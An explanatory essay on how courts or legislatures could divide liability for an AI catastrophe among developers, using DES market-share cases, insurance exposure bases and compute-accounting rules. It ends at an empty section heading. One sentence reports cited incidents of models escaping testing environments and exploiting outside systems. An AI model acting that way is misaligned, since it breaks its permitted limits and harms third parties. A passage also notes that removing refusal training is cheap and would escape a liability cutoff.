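# Compute, revenue or usage: how to divide liability for an AI catastrophe among developers

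## How liability can be divided among AI developers

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, normally makes whoever wrongfully caused an injury pay for it. This can fail in a catastrophe involving artificial intelligence (AI), either because nobody can prove whose AI system did the damage or because the company responsible cannot afford to pay. One remedy is to divide the cost among several AI developers. A court or legislature that does so must set each developer's share using a measurable quantity, called the base, such as the computing power the developer uses or the revenue it earns.

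Suppose an attacker uses a language model to write malicious code that knocks out a large region's electricity grid and causes $100 billion of damage. Investigators find that the attacker had accounts with three developers and had downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from a fourth. Any of the four models could have produced the code. Nobody can show which one did, because the attacker wiped the machines and the developers' logs are inconclusive.

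Under the ordinary rule on causation, an injured plaintiff has to prove a causal chain from the developer's conduct to the injury, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). This is hard with AI because a victim of bank login theft, for example, may never find out that AI played a part, let alone which developer's. In the grid case, each developer can blame the other three, so all four suits are likely to fail.

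If the logs do identify the model but its developer can raise only $30 billion, causation is no longer the obstacle, but $70 billion of damage still goes uncompensated. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Friedman doubts that any single AI firm could cover losses of that order.

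A base for dividing liability, such as compute, revenue or usage, is needed only when the victims cannot prove which developer caused the harm or when that developer cannot pay the whole sum. Otherwise, the developer that caused the harm pays for all of it.

The arithmetic is the same in both. Firm *i* pays

D × b_i / Σb

where D is the sum to divide, b_i is the firm's base and Σb is the total of the bases of all the liable firms. The fraction b_i / Σb is the firm's share. When the source is unknown, D is the full $100 billion and the liable firms are the four whose models might have done it. When the firm at fault cannot pay, D is only the $70 billion shortfall, and the liable firms are the other developers in the industry.

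The choice of base can move enormous sums. Say the four developers trained their models with 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 units of computation, and that their yearly AI revenues are $10 billion, $60 billion, $30 billion and nothing, since the fourth gives its model away. If the base is computation, the first developer owes $50 billion and the fourth owes $5 billion. If the base is revenue, the first owes $10 billion and the fourth owes nothing at all. (The figures are invented.)

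Five bases are the main candidates:

- Training compute is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that went into making one model, under a stated rule on what counts; a FLOP is one basic arithmetic step of a computer.
- Company compute is all the AI computing a firm does in a period, including its experiments, its training and the running of finished models.
- Revenue is the money a firm takes in over a period, either from AI products alone or from its whole business.
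- Tokens served is the amount of text a firm's models read and write for users in a period, in tokens, the units (often parts of words) that language models work with.
- User counts are the number of people or accounts that use a firm's AI products in a period, usually a month.

Whether liability is divided by compute, revenue or usage, the law would have to say which companies' figures to add together, since a firm could otherwise shift its liability to a shell company.

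### Where sharing by proportion came from

American courts worked out this kind of sharing in lawsuits over diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen that doctors prescribed until 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of the women who took it developed a fast-spreading cancer at least ten or twelve years later. By then it was usually impossible to find out which of the roughly 200 manufacturers had made the pills their mothers took.

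The starting point is the Supreme Court of California's four-to-three decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The court already had a rule for cases where the culprit was unknown, from a 1948 case in which two hunters fired toward the same man and one of them hit him in the eye. Each hunter was liable for all the harm unless he could prove he hadn't caused it. That seemed fair with two shooters, but Judith Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 manufacturers, and quite possibly none of the five had made the pills in question.

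So the court measured the likelihood that a defendant had supplied the drug by its share of all the DES sold to prevent miscarriage, not by the number of companies. Sindell asserted that Eli Lilly and five or six other firms had made 90 percent of it. If so, there was only a 10 percent chance that the company responsible was missing from a suit against those firms. Under this rule, known as market-share liability, a plaintiff who sued the makers of a "substantial" part of the market could recover from each of them a fraction of the judgment equal to its market share, unless the company proved that it could not have made the pills. One defendant had already left the case by showing that it entered the business after Sindell's birth.

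The logic of market-share liability depends on there being many suits. A firm with 20 percent of sales made about 20 percent of the harmful pills, so paying 20 percent of every judgment costs it roughly as much as fully compensating its own victims. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that, in any single suit, such a firm pays even though it most likely didn't make the pills that injured the plaintiff. The majority answered that these errors cancel out over many cases. But an AI catastrophe may happen only once, in which case the errors would not cancel out.

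In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), Wisconsin's supreme court declined to divide liability by market share alone. It thought that fair and accurate shares were close to impossible to establish, because companies had come and gone for decades and many had kept no records. Instead it adopted risk-contribution liability, which holds each company responsible for the risk it created and lets a jury set the percentages without a formula. The jury could consider market share, but also whether the company had tested the drug, whether it had led or followed others into the market, what warnings it gave and whether it kept selling after it should have known of the danger. A company could still avoid liability by proving that its product never reached the plaintiff's mother.

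In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals combined the two ideas. The judges considered Wisconsin's method the most refined available, but nearly 500 DES suits were pending in New York, and they did not want a jury to weigh the conduct of scores of companies again in each one. They had also seen California litigate local market shares for years before settling on national ones. They therefore adopted national market share. They admitted that it would not match the injuries each company had caused in New York, but justified it because national sales measured "the amount of risk of injury each defendant created to the public-at-large".

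Because the court in *Hymowitz* based liability on risk rather than causation, a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay its share even if it could prove that the plaintiff's mother had not taken its pill. The court reasoned that excusing such a company would give it a windfall for having made a more recognizable pill. Judge Mollen, who dissented on this point, noted that no other state with a collective rule had gone so far. Of the DES cases, *Hymowitz* is the closest precedent for AI, because a single catastrophe would not produce a series of cases over which each firm's payments could come to match the injuries it caused. Shares could at most reflect the risk that each firm created beforehand.

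The New York court also decided how much a plaintiff recovers when some of the firms are not in court. This depends on whether Σb in the formula covers the whole market or only the firms in court. If the makers of 90 percent of the DES are in court, the plaintiff recovers 90 percent of her damages under the first rule. Under the second, she recovers all of them, and each firm pays a ninth more than its market share. New York chose the first rule, as California had already done. The same problem would arise if an AI developer were bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts.

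### What happens when the products differ

In *Sindell* the majority stressed that "all defendants produced a drug from an identical formula". The products in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005) were less uniform. Thomas had suffered lead poisoning as a child in houses built in 1900 and 1905, and sued the makers of white lead carbonate, a pigment in old paint. Three different chemical compounds went under that name. The dissenting justices pointed out that even within one formula the amount of lead could vary by up to ten percent, and that painters mixed the pigment in as they liked. The majority of the Wisconsin Supreme Court still let the claim go ahead under the *Collins* rule, because all the pigments contained lead, the ingredient that did the harm.

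About 170 lawsuits followed the ruling, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin's "Risk-Contribution" Theory* (2021); three went to trial in 2019 and produced a $6 million judgment against three companies, but a federal appeals court reversed it in 2021. The state's standard jury instruction on the doctrine, which appears in the Wisconsin State Law Library's *Risk Contribution* (2014), covers only negligence suits begun before February 1, 2011. *Thomas* is therefore weak authority for extending the rule further.

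The opinion usefully distinguishes three senses in which products can be interchangeable: they do the same job, nobody can tell them apart, or each unit carries the same risk. The first two explain why a victim cannot identify the maker. The third makes it fair to divide liability by sales. DES was interchangeable in all three senses if sales were measured in milligrams, because a milligram carried the same risk whoever made it, while pills came in different doses.

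AI models often pass the first two tests. Several of them can write the same malicious code, and the code may carry no mark of its origin. They fail the third. A firm's danger, in the sense that matters here, is the catastrophic harm to expect from its AI work: the probability of each way a catastrophe could happen, times the size of the harm, summed over all of them. Write r_i for firm *i*'s danger per unit of whatever the base counts. Its danger is then r_i × b_i, and a share in proportion to danger would be

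r_i b_i / Σ(r b)

With DES, the risk per unit, r, was the same for every manufacturer, so it cancels and leaves each manufacturer's share of sales, b_i / Σb. With AI, r differs between developers and does not cancel. Suppose two developers serve the same number of tokens. The first has a model that helps anyone who asks. The second trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and monitors its use, which makes the model a tenth as dangerous per token. If liability is divided in proportion to danger, the first should pay 91 percent and the second 9 percent. If it is divided by tokens served, each pays half.

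The other bases have the same problem, since no FLOP, dollar or user carries a fixed amount of danger the way a milligram of DES did. Any AI base is an easily measured proxy for something hard to measure. Whether it is a decent proxy depends on how much r varies between firms, and on whether firms with a large base tend to have a high or low r. Neither question has an answer in legal doctrine. A jury under the *Collins* rule could at least hear evidence about r directly, but that would require the slow, open-ended inquiry that deterred New York.

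### Two proposals for AI

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the proposal that comes closest to choosing a base. Under "shared residual liability", if a frontier developer (one that builds the most capable models) causes a catastrophe, it pays first. If the damage exceeds its ability to pay, or another threshold set by law in advance, all the other frontier developers cover the rest. Friedman bases the proposal on state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies pay the claims of an insolvent member. Friedman wants competitors to have a financial reason to watch one another.

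Each firm would pay in proportion to its "riskiness", which a formula would approximate from inputs like compute, parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) and revenue from AI products. The formula would be patterned on those that set American banks' deposit insurance payments. Friedman gives little other detail, and does not weight the inputs or specify whether compute means the training of one model or everything a company runs. Friedman's shorter version in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* drops parameter count from the examples and refers readers to a longer paper for which firms belong to the scheme and which events trigger it.

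The missing weights matter because Friedman relies partly on this formula to limit moral hazard, the risk that a firm will be less careful if its rivals pay part of the cost. The main defense is to make the firm at fault exhaust its own money before anyone else pays. But Friedman sees reasons to keep some firms in business, such as one close to a major safety breakthrough, and in those cases relies partly on the formula to charge safer firms less. The three inputs named make it doubtful that the formula would do so. A developer that doubles its spending on safeguards keeps the same compute, the same parameter count and quite possibly the same revenue, so its share does not change. It can lower its share by shrinking, even if it becomes no safer. Friedman also argues against conventional regulation by pointing out that a fixed parameter threshold would become outdated once new designs reached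 dangerous capabilities at smaller sizes. A liability formula that includes parameter count would have the same problem.

The scheme also covers only the second of the two situations, because it applies only once a court has found a particular firm liable and that firm cannot pay. Friedman leaves that finding to the liability law in force, so the victims of the untraceable grid attack would get nothing from the scheme unless that law also changed.

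The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for American states. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, when their models cause catastrophic harm: 100 or more deaths, injury or illness to 500 people, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. It uses no proxy such as compute, revenue or usage to divide liability. Liability would instead be joint and several across the "chain of development", so victims could collect the full sum from any developer in it. The chain includes the maker of an earlier model if the harmful one was derived from it.

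A developer that has paid can then recover part of the money from the others. Each developer's share depends on how far its contribution to the model's capabilities was a proximate cause of the harm (a cause close enough for the law to count), on its role in how the model was deployed, and on how close its actions were to the harm in time and function. Compute appears in the bill as a bracketed threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the definition of a frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute's own summary, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), makes clear that this threshold helps decide who is covered but does not affect how much anyone pays.

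Where a court can establish what part each developer played in causing the harm, that is a better guide to responsibility than any proxy. The bill avoids choosing a base for dividing liability largely by limiting itself to such cases. In the untraceable grid attack, a court cannot follow the chain of development because it cannot identify the model that did the harm, where the chain begins. In the version where the developer has only $30 billion, joint and several liability helps if another developer contributed to the model and has money. If the developer built its model alone, the $70 billion shortfall remains. Friedman's scheme would apply to that shortfall, but it has to use a proxy because the firms paying did not cause the harm.

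No law in force appears to divide liability for an AI catastrophe by any of the five bases. In the United States, the common law of torts, which judges make case by case, still largely governs the development of general-purpose models, as Ramakrishnan observes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive but never adopted it, as recounted in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026). Tran also examines how nuclear power, vaccination and finance pool the cost of large harms, but deliberately does not propose a design for AI.

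## What a good base for dividing liability has to do

Insurers have long used a measurable quantity, called the exposure base, to stand in for risk. They set a price per unit of it, such as a dollar amount per car insured for a year. According to Werner and Modlin's insurance pricing textbook for the Casualty Actuarial Society, a good exposure base should be directly proportional to expected loss, be practical, and take account of any base the industry already uses.

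A base is proportional to expected loss if doubling the base doubles the expected loss, other things being equal. Insuring a house for two years should cost the insurer twice as much in claims as insuring it for one, so house-years make a good base. A $200,000 house costs more in claims than a $100,000 house, but not necessarily twice as much, so Werner and Modlin would use the insured value only to adjust the price.

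Such adjustments can change the price a lot. Workers' compensation, which covers injuries on the job, uses payroll as its base, but the price per $100 of payroll depends on the kind of job. In one of the textbook's worked examples, a retirement home pays 49 cents per $100 for clerical staff and $3.99 per $100 for health care staff. The formula for dividing liability has no adjustments of this kind, so using it is like charging the retirement home the same rate for all its staff. Its base therefore needs to track risk more closely than the ones insurers use.

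Werner and Modlin call a base practical if it is objective and insurers can obtain and verify it cheaply. Insurers often have to accept a base that tracks expected loss less closely in order to meet this test. In product liability insurance, the number of products in use tracks expected loss best, but most manufacturers can't measure it, so insurers use gross sales. Sales work better for coffee than for lawnmowers, which stay in use for years after they are sold. Open-weight models are more like lawnmowers, because people can keep using them without generating further sales for the developer.

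An objective base is also harder to cheat. Car insurers traditionally charge by the car-year because drivers who estimate their own mileage have a reason to lie. Devices that record mileage could change this, and some long-haul trucking insurance already uses miles driven. The textbook's example involves dishonest reporting, but an AI developer might also shrink its base honestly, by reorganizing its business.

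The third criterion, precedent, can't help choose a base for AI because there is none to follow, but the history of workers' compensation suggests that the first choice may last. In the 1980s many people wanted insurers to replace payroll with hours worked for the medical part of the coverage, because unionized companies paid higher wages and so higher premiums for the same risk of injury. Insurers kept payroll, partly because they feared the transition, and adjusted their pricing formulas instead. For the part of the coverage that replaces lost wages, payroll is a better base than the number of employees because benefits rise with average wages, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001).

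### Five tests

An insurer mostly wants to charge the right price. A legislature that divides liability among AI developers may also want to make them more careful, which calls for a somewhat different list. A good base would pass five tests:

- It rises with danger. A firm whose AI work is twice as dangerous as a rival's has roughly twice the base.
- Lowering danger lowers it. If a firm makes its AI work safer, by whatever means, its base falls.
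- Someone outside the firm can audit it.
- It is costly to shrink without lowering danger. Accounting changes, new subsidiaries and outsourcing should not be cheap ways to cut a firm's share.
- Firms can know it in advance, while they can still do something about it.

Insurers can worry less about whether precautions lower the base, because they can reward precautions separately. In another of Werner and Modlin's examples, a nurse who attends enough approved courses gets up to 25 percent off malpractice insurance, but the base, one nurse insured for one year, stays the same.

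A developer deciding whether to spend $200 million on monitoring needs to know in advance roughly how the spending will affect its share of liability. If a court picks the base only after the catastrophe, the developer has to guess. Even if a statute fixes the base, a firm knows only its own figure, while its share also depends on its rivals' figures. Regulators could help by publishing the industry total.

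Ideally, liability would be divided according to the danger each developer creates, but no one can measure that. Estimates vary widely even for the industry as a whole. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50 percent. An auditor could not settle that disagreement, let alone determine each firm's share of the risk.

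### How much a rough proxy can achieve

A firm that expects to pay a share of the damage from future catastrophes faces something like a tax. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of an untraceable $100 billion catastrophe, a 30 percent share costs the firm an average of $300 million a year. So the economics of taxing harmful products applies, at least roughly.

Ideally, a government would tax each product by the harm one unit does. Often it can tax only something easier to measure. American fuel-economy rules, for instance, act like a tax on each car model's rated fuel use per mile. But a car's lifetime carbon emissions also depend on how many miles it runs, and some models last much longer than others.

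Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, found a simple way to estimate how much is lost by taxing the proxy instead of the harm itself. Their method plots each product's true harm against the proxy and fits a straight line to the points. The line's R² is the fraction of the variation in harm that it explains. R² is 1 if every point lies on the line, and 0 if the line predicts harm no better than the average does. Under certain conditions, R² is also the fraction of the possible gain that the best tax on the proxy achieves.

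The reason is that the cost of a wrong tax grows with the square of the error. If the tax on a product is too low by some amount, people buy too much of it, and the excess is proportional to the error. The net harm from each extra purchase is also proportional to the error, on average. Multiplying the two gives a square. The best-fitting line is the one that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, so it is also the best tax. If h is a product's true harm per unit, t the tax on it and h̄ the average harm, the fraction of the gain achieved is

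1 − Σ(t − h)² / Σ(h̄ − h)²

which, for the best-fitting line, is R². The bottom of the fraction is the total squared error when every product pays the same tax, equal to the average harm. R² therefore measures the improvement over a uniform tax. It does not measure the improvement over no tax at all.

In the 2018 working-paper version, Jacobsen and colleagues got an R² of 0.29 for cars, so a policy based on fuel use alone achieves only about 29 percent of what it could if it also considered each model's lifespan. Other proxies do much better. The same fuel-economy rules relied on a laboratory test from 1978, although regulators had a more accurate one. The old test overstated fuel economy by a fairly predictable amount, and regressing the new ratings on the old ones gave an R² above 0.97. A regulator who corrected for the average bias would lose very little by using the old test.

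The result depends on three conditions:

- The harm done by a unit of each product stays the same whatever the tax.
- Demand responds to taxes at a constant rate over the relevant range.
- The errors in the tax are unrelated to how buyers respond. Products that the proxy overtaxes must not be unusually sensitive to price, for example, and products with similar errors must not be especially close substitutes for each other.

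When the last condition fails, R² can be too high or too low as a measure of how well the proxy works. For example, it is too low if products with similar errors are close substitutes and the other conditions hold.

It would be tempting to regress estimates of developers' danger on their compute and read off how good a base compute is. There are two problems with this. One is that the best-fitting line can start anywhere, whereas a share formula makes each firm pay in strict proportion to its base. Suppose three firms have dangers of 4, 5 and 6, and use 1, 5 and 9 units of compute. These points lie exactly on a straight line, so R² is 1. But if the firms divide a bill of 15 in proportion to compute, they pay 1, 5 and 9. The errors are 3, 0 and 3, and their squares add up to 18. If they simply paid 5 each, the errors would be 1, 0 and 1, and the squares would add up to 2. By this measure,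 dividing by compute is nine times as bad as ignoring compute altogether. (Charging each firm a flat 3.75, plus 0.25 per unit of compute, would get all three exactly right, but a legislature would have to know those numbers.)

The other, more serious problem is the condition that harm per unit stays fixed. This is reasonable enough for a car that has already left the factory, but it describes AI developers poorly because they can make the same model more or less dangerous by changing its safeguards. Jacobsen and colleagues leave the case where harm per unit responds to policy for future research, yet getting it to respond is much of the purpose of AI liability.

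### Ranking firms and rewarding precautions

In a simple example with two developers, Firm A uses 6 units of compute and has safeguards that halve its danger from 6 to 3. Firm B uses 2 units and has no safeguards, so its danger is 2. Dividing liability by compute ranks the firms correctly, since A uses more compute and is also more dangerous, but it charges A somewhat too much, at 75 percent of the bill instead of 60. A then improves its safeguards and halves its danger again, to 1.5.

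| | Compute | Danger | Share by compute | Share by danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A at first | 6 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| Firm B at first | 2 | 2 | 25% | 40% |
| Firm A with better safeguards | 6 | 1.5 | 75% | 43% |
| Firm B, unchanged | 2 | 2 | 25% | 57% |

B is now the more dangerous firm, so dividing liability by danger would give it the larger share. But A's share by compute hasn't changed. A base can therefore rank firms correctly and still not reduce a firm's share when that firm becomes safer.

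A does benefit from its better safeguards if the catastrophe is untraceable, because there is less expected harm to divide. Suppose that one unit of danger is $1 billion of expected harm a year, and that the two firms share all of it. A's improvement prevents $1.5 billion of harm a year. If shares follow danger, A saves that full amount, because its expected bill falls from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. If shares follow compute, its bill falls from 75 percent of $5 billion to 75 percent of $3.5 billion, which saves A $1.125 billion. With compute-based shares, A would refuse to spend $1.2 billion a year on the safeguards, although they prevent more harm than they cost. B would have a much weaker incentive, because halving its own danger would prevent $1 billion of harm a year but save B only $250 million.

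When a firm's precautions don't affect the base used to divide liability, the firm generally keeps only a fraction of their benefit, equal to its share of the liability. With ten firms of equal size, each keeps a tenth. If liability is instead divided according to the danger each firm creates, each firm keeps the full benefit of its precautions.

If developers are dividing the unpaid part of another developer's bill, a fixed share doesn't reward A for its own safeguards. Those safeguards don't make its rivals safer, so they change neither the shortfall nor A's share of it. Sharing the shortfall does give A a reason to press its rivals to be careful, as Friedman hopes, but almost any base, including an equal split, would do the same.

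The economist George Baker studied the same difficulty in employment contracts, where an employer often can't pay for what it wants, such as the long-run value of the business, and pays for something measurable instead. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that such contracts generally fail to give ideal incentives, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. In a later paper, Baker addressed a common mistake about what makes a measure good, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, explains the argument with a small model.

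A worker can put effort into two actions, in amounts a1 and a2. These affect both y, the thing the employer wants, and p, the thing the employer can measure:

y = f1·a1 + f2·a2 + chance

p = g1·a1 + g2·a2 + chance

Each f is an action's effect on the goal, and each g is its effect on the measure. Suppose each action costs the worker half the square of the effort put into it, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. A worker who earns b for each unit of p will then choose a1 = b·g1 and a2 = b·g2. If the second action has no effect on the measure, g2 is zero and the worker puts no effort into it, however much it would contribute to the goal.

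To apply this to AI, let y be the reduction in a firm's danger and p the reduction in its compute. The first action is to use less compute and the second is to build better safeguards. If both actions reduce danger equally per unit of effort, the f's are 1 and 1, while the g's are 1 and 0. It follows from the model that, even with the best choice of b, paying for p achieves a fraction of the full gain equal to

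(f1·g1 + f2·g2)² / [(f1² + f2²)(g1² + g2²)]

which here is one half. If safeguards are three times as effective as using less compute, it drops to one tenth. These numbers are only as good as the model, which also assumes that doing more of one action doesn't make the other more expensive. Real developers may do worse still under a compute base. Some safeguards use computing power themselves, as when a second model checks the first one's answers. If the base counts that computing, g2 is negative and the firm pays more for being careful.

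A measure should be judged by whether the actions that improve it also improve the goal. Baker wanted to correct the mistake of judging it by how closely it correlates with the goal. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the whole firm's stock price. The two may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, yet managers paid bonuses for earnings will neglect investments that pay off only in the long run. Similarly, compute and danger may both be high at firms with a lot of money and talented engineers. That correlation would make compute more useful for ranking firms by danger and would raise the R² of a regression across them, but it wouldn't show that a firm can lower its compute by making its systems safer.

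The model also covers actions that improve the measure without advancing the goal. Gibbons recounts that division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at some cost to the company. An AI developer could likewise move activity from one year to the next if the law measured its base annually. When a measure can be manipulated in this way, the best contract in the model has a smaller b. That remedy is harder to apply to liability, because the victims' losses fix the total that the firms must pay. A legislature could weaken the incentive to manipulate compute only by dividing some of the bill in another way, such as equally.

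Lawyers and economists distinguish between a firm's level of activity and its level of care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives the example of a driver, for whom activity is how many miles they drive and care is how cautiously they drive. All five candidate bases mainly measure activity, probably because care is harder to assess. Trout notes that insurers often have this problem, which makes care harder for them to encourage. A charge on activity can still be useful. If more compute makes AI more dangerous and safeguards can't do much about it, then using less compute is the main precaution available, and a compute base rewards it. But a compute base doesn't reward safeguards, so it works less well the more they can reduce the danger.

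### Paying victims and preventing harm

One could object that this standard is too strict and that almost any base is better than none. After a catastrophe, victims need money, and they receive the same $100 billion whether A and B divide it 75/25 or 60/40.

To be compensated, victims need the shares to add up to the full damages, the firms to be able to pay them, and the calculation not to take years of litigation. They don't need the shares to reflect how dangerous each firm's work is. The choice of base still matters to them because it affects whether the firms can pay. In the grid case, a compute base assigns $5 billion to the developer with no revenue, and the victims may never collect it. A revenue base avoids this. If compensation were the only aim, the sensible base would be whichever is easiest to audit and falls on firms that can pay, and it wouldn't need to be a proxy for danger.

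Deterrence depends on how a firm's payments change when it becomes safer. A rough base can still help here, compared with no sharing. If nobody pays for an untraceable catastrophe, A saves nothing by preventing one, but under a compute base it saves 75 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents. However, an equal split would also save each of the two firms 50 cents. The objection is therefore a good argument for having some rule, but a weak one for choosing compute, revenue or any other particular base. A rough base can also do harm if firms spend money to shrink their base or cut back on safeguards that happen to increase it.

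How much the base needs to reward care depends on what else the law does. If regulators already require good safeguards and check that developers have them, a base that merely gets victims paid may be enough. If liability is supposed to be the main reason for developers to take care, a developer's base needs to fall when it takes more care.

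## Compute used to train a model

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate, which makes it a natural first candidate for dividing liability. A developer doesn't need to count the operations one by one. For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The training program then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve the model's prediction of the next token. This takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP per parameter.

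Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. Many newer models send each token through only a small part of the network, and N is then the number of parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Putting the larger number into the formula would overstate its training compute 18 times. (This is also a reason to doubt parameter count, one of the inputs in Friedman's liability formula.)

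After this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as math problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to good scores. Writing an attempt costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from it costs another 6. Suppose that Meta's model wrote 2 trillion tokens of attempts and learned from half of them. That would add

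2 × N × (2 × 10^12) + 6 × N × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

or about 11 percent of the pretraining figure.

An auditor can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying chip hours by the chip's top speed and by the fraction of that speed the run achieved. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for this model. At the chip's top speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, that comes to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, almost three times the formula's result. Most of the gap exists because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data.

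The 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts both methods but calls the formula more precise. Its version of the hardware method assumes the chip always runs at top speed, with no correction for waiting. So two developers with identical runs the size of Meta's could report 3.8 units using the formula and 11 using the hardware method, and would then pay 26 and 74 percent of a shared bill. A European Commission study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* also covers both methods and says they need to be standardized.

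### What to count

Pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*. Whether a rule also counted other kinds of training compute therefore made little difference to the total. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and for producing synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models.

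The table shows two invented firms that use the same total amount of compute in different ways.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its largest model | 40 | 40 |
| Pretraining of its other released models | 30 | 0 |
| Failed and discarded runs | 20 | 5 |
| Synthetic data for the largest model | 2 | 30 |
| Later training of the largest model | 8 | 25 |

Firm A's share depends on the rule:

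- If the law counts only the pretraining of each firm's largest model, A pays 50 percent.
- If it adds the pretraining of the other released models, A pays 64 percent.
- If it also adds failed runs, A pays 67 percent.
- If it counts everything that went into the largest model, but no other models and no failed runs, A pays 34 percent.
- If it counts everything in the table, A is back at 50 percent.

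On a $100 billion bill, the highest and lowest of these differ by about $32 billion, even though neither firm has become safer or more dangerous.

If only the largest model counts, an auditor needs to examine just one project. But this measure ignores every other model that could cause a catastrophe, and developers could easily exploit it. Under the Forum's rules, models trained separately still count as separate models when a developer combines them in one system. A developer could therefore train ten specialist models with 4 units of compute each, add a small program that sends each question to the right one, and report a base of 4 instead of 40.

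Adding up all the runs closes that loophole, but a legislature has to decide when an old model stops counting. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model and may not know how many people still use it. The law would also need to avoid counting the same pretraining run more than once, since developers often make several products from a single pretrained model.

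The Forum leaves out discarded versions because the information in them isn't explicitly part of the final model. This is reasonable for estimating what the final model can do, but less reasonable for assigning liability, because a model can do damage before its developer discards it. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. A developer also learns from its failed runs. But counting them requires distinguishing failed runs from ordinary experiments, and a firm may run thousands of experiments.

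Generating synthetic data can add a lot to the compute used to train a model. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token needs 10^25 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens, more than a quarter of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. There is also the question of whether to count the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

Dividing liability by training compute is harder when one company fine-tunes, or further trains, another company's model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that cutoff is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's refusal training takes a tiny fraction of that, so a company that did so would bear no liability under a rule with the same cutoff.

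### Narrow rules and broad ones

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader approach than the Forum's. Its seven principles aim to give companies fewer ways to game the count, avoid discouraging work that reduces risk, and make the rules work the same way across companies and jurisdictions.

The Forum's rules are weakest at preventing gaming. They exclude discarded versions, separately trained components, and all but the best variant of each pretrained model in a period such as six months, and they let the developer judge which variant is best. Some of the other exclusions are harmless. For example, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, which can increase the operations in a run by up to a third. The Forum doesn't count the repeated work because it doesn't make the model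 more capable. The formula already leaves it out, but a count based on chip time includes it unless someone subtracts it.

The Forum also counts every operation equally, whether the chip works with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and permits approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. Equal counting is simple to apply. If the law instead gave less precise operations less weight, a developer could reduce its compute total by switching to them.

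The most important difference for liability is that Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risk, so using compute on safeguards wouldn't increase what a developer has to pay. The Forum's brief has no such exemption, although its narrow definition of a model would exclude a separately trained model that monitors the main one.

The exemption is hard to apply because it is unclear what "only" covers. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more likely to obey a safety rule and also makes it a better product. A model built to detect harmful answers can later score answers in reinforcement learning, which may make the main model more capable. If two firms each have a base of 40 units and one persuades the auditor that 10 of its units were safety work, its share falls from 50 to about 43 percent, saving it about $7 billion on a $100 billion bill.

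An auditor could test the model before and after the supposed safety work and refuse the exemption if its general abilities had improved. That would catch the most obvious relabeling, but it would also penalize a firm whose genuine safety work made its model more useful. A short list of exempt activities, such as running dangerous-capability tests, would cause fewer disputes but would go out of date as researchers invented new safeguards.

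Even a perfect exemption would only stop safety work from raising a developer's share. It wouldn't lower it.

### Thresholds in current law

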